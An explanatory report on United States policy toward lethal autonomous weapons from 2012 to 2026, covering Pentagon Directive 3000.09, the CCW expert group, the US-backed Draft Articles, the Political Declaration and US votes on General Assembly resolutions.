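# The United States position on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations

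## Autonomous weapons, the UN convention and the US case against a ban, 2012–2020

The US military defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition includes systems that navies have had since the 1980s, such as Phalanx and Aegis. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship, and Aegis is a much larger shipboard system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles. Both have modes in which they select and fire at incoming objects automatically, because a human gunner would be too slow. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States wrote that the definition was meant to describe weapons like these, which militaries had used for decades without controversy.

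The debate is about possible future weapons, such as a drone that searches a district for armored vehicles or people and attacks whatever its sensors match to its target. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a term that has long lacked an agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, reports that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organizations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. The United States has opposed a binding treaty throughout these discussions.

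### The convention and the campaign

The talks take place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Its bans and restrictions are in protocols, which states join separately, on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states agreed on it before armies had begun using the weapon.

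The parties decide by consensus, so a formal objection from one state can block a new protocol or even a mandate to negotiate one. Governments frustrated by this rule negotiated treaties outside the convention to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, neither of which the United States joined.

The parties began their work on autonomous weapons with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, which could discuss the subject but not negotiate. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, which first met in November 2017. Diplomats, military officers and lawyers fill most of the seats, and civil society groups also take part. The United States prefers this forum to any other, partly, it says, because the forum decides by consensus. It argues that work elsewhere may leave out important states and produce conflicting standards.

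Stop Killer Robots is the coalition of nongovernmental organizations that has pressed hardest for a treaty. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched it in London in April 2013 to demand a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The coalition later refined its position and now wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or cannot be used with meaningful human control, and that regulates the rest.

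The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role as guardian of international humanitarian law (IHL, the law governing conduct in armed conflict), is outside the coalition but took a similar position. In May 2021 it recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene.

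### Directive 3000.09

US policy predates all of these talks. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, the same week that Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its first long report calling for a ban. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's declared purpose was to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful, whether they came from human error, bad software or an enemy's cyberattack. The term covers accidental attacks on civilians or friendly troops. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the GGE, gives the less obvious example of a strike on an authorized target after the sides have negotiated a cease-fire.

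The central requirement is that designers build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. Testing must be realistic and include an adversary who adapts. Operators need training and an interface they can understand and use to switch functions on and off.

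Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attack. The 2012 text exempted these weapons only if they did not select humans as targets. Semi-autonomous weapons, a separate class that includes most homing missiles, engage only targets that a person has selected.

The Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, an official told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group to steer programs through review, but no major new limits.

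On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. Earlier that year, in a public dispute, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

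A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. In late July, Tan (2026) was still debating what the update should contain, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September. News reports up to early December mention no new text, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, but this is unconfirmed.

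### Is existing law enough?

The US case at the United Nations starts from the claim that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The US paper *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), written for the GGE's first session, called that law a robust and appropriate framework for all weapons. Three of its rules are central. Distinction means attacking only military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to reduce the risk to civilians.

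The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the most careful of the working papers, describes how these rules would apply in three situations.

- An operator sees an enemy air-defense battery and fires a missile that recognizes the battery's radar emissions and steers itself there. Legally this is almost the same as firing an unguided missile. The autonomous function would make the weapon unlawful only if it left the missile incapable of lawful use.
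- A machine advises and a person decides, as when a radar computes where a mortar shell came from. Whether a commander may rely on the machine depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, on what the other evidence shows, and on how urgent the decision is. With a high error rate, no hurry and contrary evidence, the commander should look further before striking.
- The machine engages targets that the commander did not know about on activating it. A defensive system that shoots down whatever rocket arrives is one example, and a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass is another. Here the commander can respect distinction by intending to hit a class of military objects, provided the system is reliable, and can respect proportionality by estimating the risk to civilians beforehand.

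Nearly all the controversy is about the third situation. The Red Cross agrees that existing law applies, but worries that the person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. That person must therefore make a legal judgment that holds for as long as the weapon runs and for everything that comes within range. This is manageable for a ship under missile attack on the open sea, but may not be for a weapon that hunts vehicles around a town for a day. IHL sets no numerical limits on how long such a weapon may run or how large an area it may cover, and governments that read the same general rules in good faith could settle on very different limits, so the Red Cross has asked for specific ones.

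In 2018 the United States called new international standards for human-machine interaction impractical, because technology might make them obsolete soon after states agreed on them. It said states should instead compare practice and review their own weapons. By 2024 it was arguing that states should first clarify how existing law applies and then see whether any gaps remain.

The third situation is lawful only if the weapon is reliable, and reliability depends on testing and review. Yet the United States wrote in 2017 that the law of war does not, as such, require rigorous testing. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) adds that the United States does not regard Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges the treaty's parties to review new weapons, as customary law binding on all states. The United States tests and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, but on its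 reading a country outside the protocol could skip both without breaking a specific rule. This seems a good reason for states to want a treaty, but the working papers offer them only the exchange of good practice.

### People, machines and blame

Critics in the early years often objected that no robot could weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The United States replied that the law puts duties on states and people and does not require a robot to make that judgment. The law has never required a homing missile, for example, to work out whether its target is a military objective. It requires only that people be able to use the weapon lawfully. The GGE adopted the same view in its 2019 report.

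The United States is right on the narrow point that the law applies to people. The Red Cross agrees but, unlike the United States, concludes that a person must therefore be able to judge a particular attack, which is hard when the weapon's user does not know the target.

Assigning blame is a harder problem. The United States wrote in 2018 that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that a commander who uses one remains responsible for doing so. States are responsible for what their armed forces do. Automatic logs might even make investigations easier.

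Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic took the opposite view in *Mind the Gap* (2015). War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, which an operator who launches a tested weapon in good faith does not have. Commanders are responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but a machine cannot commit a crime. Victims who sue the US military or its contractors face legal immunities.

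The United States concedes much of this. According to its 2017 paper, accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if civilians die, and the law judges commanders on what they knew at the time. Both sides therefore accept that a weapon could kill civilians by mistake without anyone being convicted. US officials say the law treats any equipment failure this way. Human Rights Watch expects autonomy to make such deaths more common, a factual prediction that the US papers do not test. It also thinks someone should answer for a machine's decision to kill, which is a question that accident statistics cannot settle.

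### Judgment and control

Many states and campaigners want the phrase "meaningful human control" in law, but US officials do not use it in their own policies because, they argue, a person can control a weapon without exercising judgment over its use. In its 2018 paper, the United States described an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little, if any, judgment, pressing a button by reflex to approve each strike the system recommends.

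The paper also gives an opposite example, in which a pilot briefly loses control but gets the result any pilot would want. A US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. On this view, control is a means of carrying out human intentions, not an end in itself.

The button example is good, but it weakens the campaigners' case less than it seems to, because they included the word "meaningful" in their phrase to exclude exactly that operator. Stop Killer Robots wants a person who understands the target and its surroundings, has time to think and can call off the attack. The aircraft example is weaker because a system that prevents a crash does not choose whom to kill.

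The two camps mainly disagree about whether the law should set a minimum level of human involvement. The standard of "appropriate" judgment sets none. The United States argues that less human involvement may be more appropriate for Phalanx, and such cases will become more common as engineers improve the machines. An army can use this standard to police itself, but it would be very hard to show that another government had breached it.

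### Would a ban cost civilian lives?

The humanitarian part of the US case depends most on evidence. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists many examples: munitions that destroy themselves if they miss, software that searches drone video for signs of civilians, better estimates of blast damage, and sensors that locate the source of gunfire in under a second. Its main historical example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which US aircraft attacked in hundreds of sorties over seven years before destroying it with a few laser-guided bombs.

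Most of these are not autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's own definition. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) repeats the directive's exclusions, which include laser-guided munitions that an operator steers by hand. Video software is not a weapon at all. The remaining examples are mainly the land-based Phalanx, which shoots at incoming rockets and mortar shells, and the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions search for armored vehicles. The CBU-105 is an awkward example because Human Rights Watch, which investigated attacks with it in Yemen from 2015 onward, found submunitions that had failed to work as designed.

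The papers make a strong case that precision spares civilians, but offer little evidence that letting the machine choose the target does. The critics' evidence is no stronger. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that telling a fighter from a civilian can mean reading a frightened person's intentions, which it thought machines could not do. That prediction may not hold as technology changes. The Red Cross's point about unpredictability has firmer support, since the United States itself acknowledged in 2018 that operators often cannot see how current AI systems work, though it hoped that research on explainable AI would help.

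The United States infers from the claimed benefits that new bans would backfire by delaying "smart" weapons and favoring "dumb" ones that may put civilians at greater risk. The strength of this argument depends on what is banned. A ban on everything in the US definition would take Phalanx off ships, while the Red Cross's version would leave it there and would not affect ordinary guided missiles. A ban limited to weapons that target people might push armies back toward artillery, but neither side has produced much data on this. The United States also cautioned in 2017 against reading its argument as a duty to use smart weapons where they are available, a caution that is in tension with the argument itself.

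The objection to targeting people is moral, so better data would not end the dispute. The Red Cross holds that letting a sensor reading trigger someone's death undermines human dignity, and Stop Killer Robots speaks of "digital dehumanization". This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. The United States judges a technology by its results and argues that if it advances values such as the protection of civilians, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining.

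Both sides appeal to the Martens Clause of 1899, which keeps the "laws of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" in force where no treaty rule applies. US officials treat it as guidance for assessing each new weapon, while Human Rights Watch, in *Heed the Call* (2018), treats it as a reason to ban autonomous weapons.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The last US premise is about definitions. Some governments wanted to reserve the term LAWS for very advanced machines. China, for example, proposed in 2018 that such a weapon must be impossible to stop once started and able to learn on its own. The United States had already argued against this approach in 2017, writing that the law does not distinguish between rockets that burn solid and liquid fuel, and should not distinguish between weapons by the kind of algorithm they run. It argued that the law should consider how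 people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. It also warned that technical categories would become outdated and that a focus on the machine would feed fears based more on science fiction than on fact.

Critics have little to object to in the US definition, since the Red Cross also defines the weapons by function, as ones that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The two sides disagreed about the purpose of a definition. In 2017 the United States thought the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) did not need a definition, and called it premature to draft one with a view to a ban. Campaigners saw this as a way to delay negotiations, because states cannot easily write a treaty about something they have not defined. In 2024 the United States gave some ground, acknowledging that disagreement about which weapons were under discussion had divided states over what the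 outcome should be.

### The guiding principles of 2019

For all this, the GGE did agree on something. It adopted ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW parties endorsed the full set that November, the United States among them. The principles are not binding. Their main points are these:

- IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS.
- Humans keep responsibility for decisions to use them, since accountability cannot pass to machines.
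- Human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law, and its form may vary with the weapon and the setting.
- States should review the legality of new weapons, assess risks, and guard against hacking, theft and proliferation.
- States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law, and should avoid describing machines as if they were people.
- Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

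Most of this closely matches the US working papers. Campaigners won the inclusion of human responsibility and the reference to human-machine interaction, but not a prohibition, a requirement of human control or a promise to negotiate.

The United States called the principles a foundation for the group's future work and in September 2020 proposed conclusions to build on them. In one, the GGE would have agreed that a commander who does not expressly intend to strike any specific target may lawfully activate a weapon that selects its own targets, under the conditions set out in the 2019 paper. Similar conditions appeared in the Draft Articles that the United States later offered in place of a treaty.

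## US-backed proposals in place of a treaty, 2021–2025

The CCW parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years, where they can give the GGE a new mandate, including one to negotiate a treaty. Treaty supporters hoped for that mandate at the sixth conference, in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021. The United States refused and suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead. Over the next four years, it set out similar ideas in written proposals with a growing group of allies.

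### The 2021 Review Conference

Human Rights Watch (2021) counted 40 countries that wanted new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons. They included Brazil, Pakistan, South Africa and China, although China wanted to ban only the weapons' use. In *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, Peter Maurer (2021), president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked the conference to turn the prohibitions and limits it had recommended in May into binding law.

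The United States had proposed its alternative to a treaty on 2 December, at a preparatory meeting of the GGE. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reports that the US official Josh Dorosin rejected a legally binding instrument and said the best way to make progress was "a non-binding code of conduct", which would help states behave responsibly and comply with the law. At the conference itself, the United States proposed that the parties spend two years considering such a code. Human Rights Watch reported that few supported the idea. It objected that voluntary measures would make widespread development and use of the weapons easier, and wanted governments to negotiate outside the CCW, as they had on landmines and cluster munitions.

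The conference only told the GGE to meet for ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for this outcome. Boulanin's chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, puts more of the blame on Russia. Before the conference, Russia, India and Cuba had opposed most of the GGE's draft report, which left the conference little of substance to build on. Sixteen states then issued a statement condemning Russia, without naming it, for abusing the consensus rule.

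The two accounts are compatible. The United States was among the states that refused treaty talks, while Russia also resisted most of what the GGE might have adopted short of a treaty. The United States did want the Geneva talks to produce a result, as long as it was not legally binding.

### Principles and good practices, 2022

The following year, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), which the United States submitted with Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, came closest to a draft of the code. The GGE met in March, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and delegates spent the first two days of the five-day session arguing over whether and how to meet. The chair then made the meeting informal so that states could discuss one another's proposals. States submitted ten proposals that year.

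Much of the six-nation paper reuses earlier wording by design. Many of its 36 paragraphs end with a reference to the GGE report that supplied the wording, and one inserts a phrase about LAWS into a sentence from the CCW's preamble. The United States later explained that the sponsors wanted to turn the group's past consensus into a document that could guide what states do.

The six governments wrote that the paper's guidance matters most when an operator relies on a weapon to select and engage targets and has not identified a specific target before activating it. For such weapons they recommended legal reviews, realistic testing, controls that operators can readily understand, training, and reports on incidents that may have broken the law. They also suggested limiting the types of target, and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The Red Cross had proposed limits on the same four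 things in 2021, but it wanted them to be binding. The paper lists them as measures that states "can include", and governments would "intend to" implement the whole document "as appropriate".

Boulanin sorts the year's proposals into two groups. The first consists of the US-led paper, a separate British one and a Russian one, all based on the assumption that existing law was enough. The second consists of proposals for new limits, either in a treaty or through a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The head of the US delegation repeatedly told the meeting that "form should follow function", and US officials said it was too early to choose a treaty as the legal form. They also said that their paper and the two-tier approach were not mutually exclusive.

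In July 2022 the chair tried to write the common ground into the GGE's report. Russia and Cuba, and to some extent India, objected to most of it, and the final report recommended only that states "intensify" their consideration of the proposals. The United States values the consensus rule, but the rule had blocked even non-binding conclusions, including some close to US views.

Just before the GGE met in March 2023, a State Department spokesperson said treaty negotiations were likely to fail while states disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’*. The spokesperson urged treaty supporters to back the joint paper, "even if they only do so as an intermediate step".

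### The Draft Articles

That month the same six governments reworked their paper into a more treaty-like form. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) has seven articles in its 13 March version. Poland joined for the next revision, and the passages the United States quoted from that revision in 2024 are nearly identical to the March text. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined in 2024. Czechia joined for the 2025 version, which kept the title and had eleven sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The sponsors are the United States and ten of its military allies. France and Germany, which are also allies, are not sponsors. In 2022 they had joined a different paper that favored the two-tier approach.

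The articles define these weapons in almost the same way as the Pentagon, but add the verb "identify" and the phrase "with lethal force". The British campaign group Article 36 (2023) objected to "lethal", arguing that death can result from using any weapon and is not a characteristic of particular ones. The GGE on LAWS's own December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), also includes "identify".

Article 1 is about design. Engineers must not design an autonomous weapon to do any of the following:

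- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
- conduct engagements that would "invariably" cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage;
- conduct engagements for which the commanders and operators using it would not be responsible.

Developers must also make it possible to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of its use. This work "should" include rigorous testing and legal review, along with possible features such as self-destruct mechanisms and limits on how long a weapon runs.

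The remaining rules apply mostly to users of the weapon. Under Article 2, anyone who relies on a machine to identify, select or engage a target must do so in good faith, with due diligence, and in light of the information available at the time. Whether relying on the machine is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives customary military practice offers, and how urgent the situation is. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can therefore rely on an automatic gun more readily than a patrol with an hour to spare can rely on an automatic rifle.

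Under Article 3's rule on distinction, commanders and operators must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, or to deny the enemy access to a location that is itself a military objective. The weapon must also be reliable enough in the circumstances to direct force at those targets or keep it within that location.

Article 4's proportionality rule bars commanders from using the weapon when they have assessed that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. They should consider how many civilians and military targets are likely to be in the area while the weapon runs, how well the weapon distinguishes between them, how dangerous each strike would be to people nearby, what precautions would achieve, and what the attack would gain. Because the prohibition depends on the commander's own assessment, a commander who carelessly judges the risk acceptable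 would not breach it, though the due-diligence test and ordinary law would still apply.

Article 5, on precautions, suggests moving the attack to a place or time with fewer civilians, giving warnings, monitoring the weapon, or choosing a smaller munition. It adds that commanders "may need to consider" an autonomous weapon if using one would be a feasible precaution. This moves partway toward a duty to use such weapons, although in 2017 the United States had cautioned against inferring a duty to use smart weapons from their benefits.

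Under Article 6, which covers accountability, states should deploy these weapons only within a system that includes training in the law, a responsible chain of command, incident reports and investigations.

### A drone that hunts armored vehicles

Suppose a commander sends a drone to strike any armored vehicle it finds in a ten-kilometer square over six hours. Nobody knows in advance which vehicles will be there.

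None of the three design prohibitions covers the drone, because its makers built it to attack military vehicles. The commander also meets the intent test, because tanks that may turn up are "potential targets". The remaining issues are reliability and expected harm. Armored vehicles are usually military objectives, but armies also have armored ambulances, and peacekeepers and journalists travel in armored cars. A commander who knew that the software could not tell these vehicles from military objectives, and that a peacekeeping convoy was due, could hardly claim good faith or due diligence.

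Ordinary error is harder to judge. If the software mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for an armored vehicle and 400 trucks pass through the square in six hours, the commander should expect about two strikes on trucks. If only 20 trucks pass, the commander should expect about one strike in ten missions. Under Article 4, the commander is to consider both the error rate and the traffic, but neither Article 3 nor Article 4 indicates how many such strikes would be too many. The commander also chooses the size of the square and the length of the mission, and can lower the risk by reducing either.

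The articles would allow the drone to operate without anyone monitoring it. They list monitoring as one of several precautions that "may" be feasible, so the drone could keep searching for targets if the enemy jammed its radio link. They also would not rule out a drone that searches for soldiers instead of vehicles, provided it was reliable enough.

A rule requiring meaningful human control would change some of these answers, depending on who drafted it. According to Boulanin, Chile and Mexico recommended in 2022 that systems allow constant human supervision. Under that rule, the drone could fly with a working video link and an operator able to call off each attack, but it would have to stop attacking if the link failed, however low its error rate. That would seriously limit an army that expected jamming. On a looser reading, a commander who had just surveyed an empty valley might have enough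 control over a 20-minute mission there without watching all of it. A six-hour mission around a busy road would probably fail the requirement on any reading, because no one could know the surroundings of each target.

In a working paper for the GGE, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Those weapons could not attack a pickup truck that fighters had borrowed, since it is military only because of how they are using it. The Draft Articles would allow attacks on both kinds of object.

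### Do the articles add anything?

In 2021 Human Rights Watch criticized voluntary proposals because they would not create new law. This is also the main criticism of the Draft Articles, and it is correct about the prohibitions. Article 7 provides that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". The law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause excessive harm, so a weapon that could do nothing else would have no lawful use. The word "invariably" narrows the second prohibition further, since a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine uses out of ten would not fall under it. It is hard to think of a weapon that the third prohibition would cover. The United States holds that commanders remain responsible for their use of autonomous weapons, and on that view very few weapons could conduct engagements for which commanders were not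 responsible.

The United States replies that reaffirming the law is not enough and that states should spell out how each rule applies to these weapons. Portugal had suggested something similar in 2021, a "compendium" of how existing law applies. Other delegations answered that taking stock was the wrong exercise for such an urgent problem.

The US reply is better than its critics acknowledge. Most of the legal dispute is about commanders who do not know what their weapon will hit, and the phrase "potential targets" settles that dispute in the commanders' favor. The Red Cross doubts that such commanders can always make the judgments the law requires. If the GGE adopted the articles by consensus, its members would be on record as agreeing that such commanders often can. That would be a substantial result, although it would mainly confirm that existing practice is lawful.

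The articles are much less useful on questions of degree. They require "adequate" reliability and "feasible" precautions, and two armies could interpret those words so differently that one would fly the drone over a valley for 20 minutes and the other would fly it beside a town for a day. A treaty that relied only on the word "meaningful" would have the same problem, because that word is no more exact. A flat prohibition on targeting people would be clearer, which is one reason to want it even for people who aren't persuaded by the argument from dignity.

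Article 1 includes rigorous testing and legal review, which the United States regards as things that development "should" involve, not as duties binding on every state. The sponsors could also have easily improved the article by making both obligatory. That would have added something new and required little change from the United States, which already does both, though it would have required a binding document.

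### The Political Declaration

The United States also worked outside the CCW. In February 2023, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague. The declaration is not binding, and it covers every military use of AI, including many that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. One example is an intelligence program that misidentifies civilians as terrorists, leading a person to order an attack on them.

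The text draws on Pentagon policy. Breaking Defense reported that the version presented in The Hague called for human control over nuclear weapons, testing throughout a system's life, clearly defined missions and a way to shut systems down. By 2024 the United States was describing ten measures and regular exchanges among the governments that had endorsed them. In May of that year it counted more than 50 endorsing states, far more than have ever sponsored the Draft Articles.

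Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "feeble" and "a significant step backwards". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, told Breaking Defense that the principles were commendable but that any state could endorse them and then violate them with impunity. A Pentagon spokesperson answered that the declaration was meant to accompany the joint proposal in Geneva, not replace it.

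The campaigners have a point about autonomous weapons themselves, since the declaration prohibits none of them and is less detailed than the Draft Articles about when a commander may use one. But "backwards" seems too strong, because the declaration also deals with software that no treaty proposal in Geneva would have covered. The declaration's standing in 2026 is unclear. Endorsing it created no legal duties, so the United States could let it lapse without formally withdrawing.

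## US votes in the General Assembly, 2023–2026

Treaty supporters, led by Austria, also took the issue outside the CCW to the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. States have voted there on a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and against the one in 2025.

General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Computer Weekly noted in its coverage of the first one on autonomous weapons that only Security Council resolutions are binding and that most others serve to build consensus. The Assembly can still use them to commission a report, call a meeting or keep a subject on its agenda. States vote on each resolution twice, first in October or November in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, and then in the full Assembly, usually in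 December.

### Why treaty supporters turned to the Assembly

In statements to the UN Secretary-General, many governments and campaign groups complained that the GGE had made no notable progress after years of talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Russia had managed to get much of the content removed from a GGE report in 2022, but in the Assembly it could only vote no.

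Seventy states joined a statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee in 2022, and Stop Killer Robots (2023) described the General Assembly's first resolution on them as building on that statement. On 5 October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

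The Assembly also includes more than 60 states that have not joined the CCW. These states can attend the GGE as observers but cannot take part in its decisions.

The United States warns that work outside the CCW may leave out important states, which is a serious objection. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, for example, by majority vote in 2013, after talks under a consensus rule had failed. By 2025 the treaty had 117 parties, not including the United States, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). Iran said at the same meeting that it could not accept calls to join a treaty adopted without consensus.

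Treaty supporters can reply that a treaty with 117 parties is better than a consensus that is never reached. That argument depends largely on whether a rule on autonomous weapons would be worth having if the states most likely to build them did not join.

### The votes

The figures give the votes for, the votes against and the abstentions.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | US vote |
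|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No |
| 2026 | No number yet | 163 in favor | No result reported by early December | Unconfirmed |

The totals vary mainly because some delegations miss votes. In December 2024, 184 states took part, compared with 167 a year earlier, and a record 166 voted yes, although the share voting yes was slightly lower. Human Rights Watch (2024) said the record highlighted the urgent need to open treaty negotiations. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, Botswana, Grenada and three other states that had not voted yes in November did so in December. In all six votes with full results, between 90 and 93 percent of participating states voted yes, so the US change of side in 2025 barely affected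 the outcome.

### How Washington could vote yes

In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect and report on the views of governments and others. It also put autonomous weapons on its agenda for the following year. It did not call for negotiations, as the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in a blog post, according to Computer Weekly.

States could support the resolution for very different reasons. Egypt's delegate, after voting yes in the committee, said an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The United States could vote yes without accepting that view. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, it defended the GGE and promoted the Draft Articles.

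The 2024 resolution went further by creating a second forum, informal consultations in New York in 2025. These would be the first talks on the subject to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The United States had long argued that parallel work could produce conflicting standards, so its yes vote was more of a concession this time. But participants could not negotiate a treaty at the consultations.

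The yes votes were therefore compatible with US policy. They had few drawbacks for the United States and left the GGE's mandate unchanged. They also set the United States apart from Russia, which voted no both times. That this was a motive is an inference, but a plausible one a year or two after the invasion of Ukraine.

In *Killer Robots* (2024), published less than two weeks after the first Assembly vote, Human Rights Watch urged the states that had voted yes to promote treaty negotiations. Many of them already did, but the United States did not, so a yes vote did not necessarily mean support for a treaty.

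### The New York consultations

After the consultations in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York and pass a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

Russia's delegate said the talks had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The US delegate called the talks "not helpful" without giving details.

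Russia's description may well be accurate, since informal talks produce no decisions and governments had been stating their positions for a decade. But the talks were partly meant to hear from states outside the CCW, whose views were not yet on record, even if other states had already expressed similar ones.

### The stated reasons for the 2025 no

In October 2025, Austria and 20 other states submitted the next draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In this cautious text, the sponsors expressed appreciation for the New York consultations but did not schedule more. They acknowledged that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, as the United States had said for years. Their main request, in operative paragraph 3, was that the CCW parties work toward completing the GGE's elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

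On 23 October the United States called the GGE "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS" in its statement *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025). On 4 November its delegate told the committee that the United States had voted against the resolution, but the chair had postponed the vote, which took place two days later.

The delegate said the United States opposed the text because it strongly supported the GGE, and raised four objections:

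- The seventh paragraph of the preamble did not reflect what the CCW parties had agreed. In it, the sponsors praised the GGE's "substantial progress" and called the chair's rolling text "a significant milestone".
- Operative paragraph 3, with its reference to negotiations, did not reflect what they had agreed either.
- The resolution endorsed the New York consultations.
- The Assembly would take up the subject again in 2026, while the CCW process was still under way and before anyone knew the result of the Review Conference.

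The objection to the preamble is the hardest to understand, because the United States had praised the GGE's "significant progress" 12 days earlier. The delegate did not explain the objection, but the United States may have opposed the status the paragraph gave the rolling text, which was the chair's draft and not an agreed document.

The US objection to operative paragraph 3 is stronger. The GGE's 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", and it did not commit anyone to negotiate afterward. Russia made the same complaint in more detail, accusing the sponsors of trying to revise the mandate. But the paragraph did not use the word "treaty", and states can also negotiate a non-binding text. The US delegate looked forward to "further deliberations and consensus" on a future instrument, which is fairly close to what the sponsors asked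 for.

The last two objections are somewhat inconsistent with earlier US votes. The United States had voted for the resolution that created the New York consultations, and in 2023 it had voted to put the subject on the next year's agenda. But the 2026 calendar was a new problem, because the committee would vote just before the Review Conference. Delegations might spend October arguing over language that they would have to negotiate again in Geneva in November.

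### Allies with the same worries

Other governments shared the US preference for the GGE but did not vote against the resolution. The United Kingdom spoke for 15 states, including all ten other sponsors of the Draft Articles. They said any future negotiations must take place within the CCW and not prejudge the outcome. They also thanked Austria for its constructive approach and supported the resolution's call for the GGE to finish its work.

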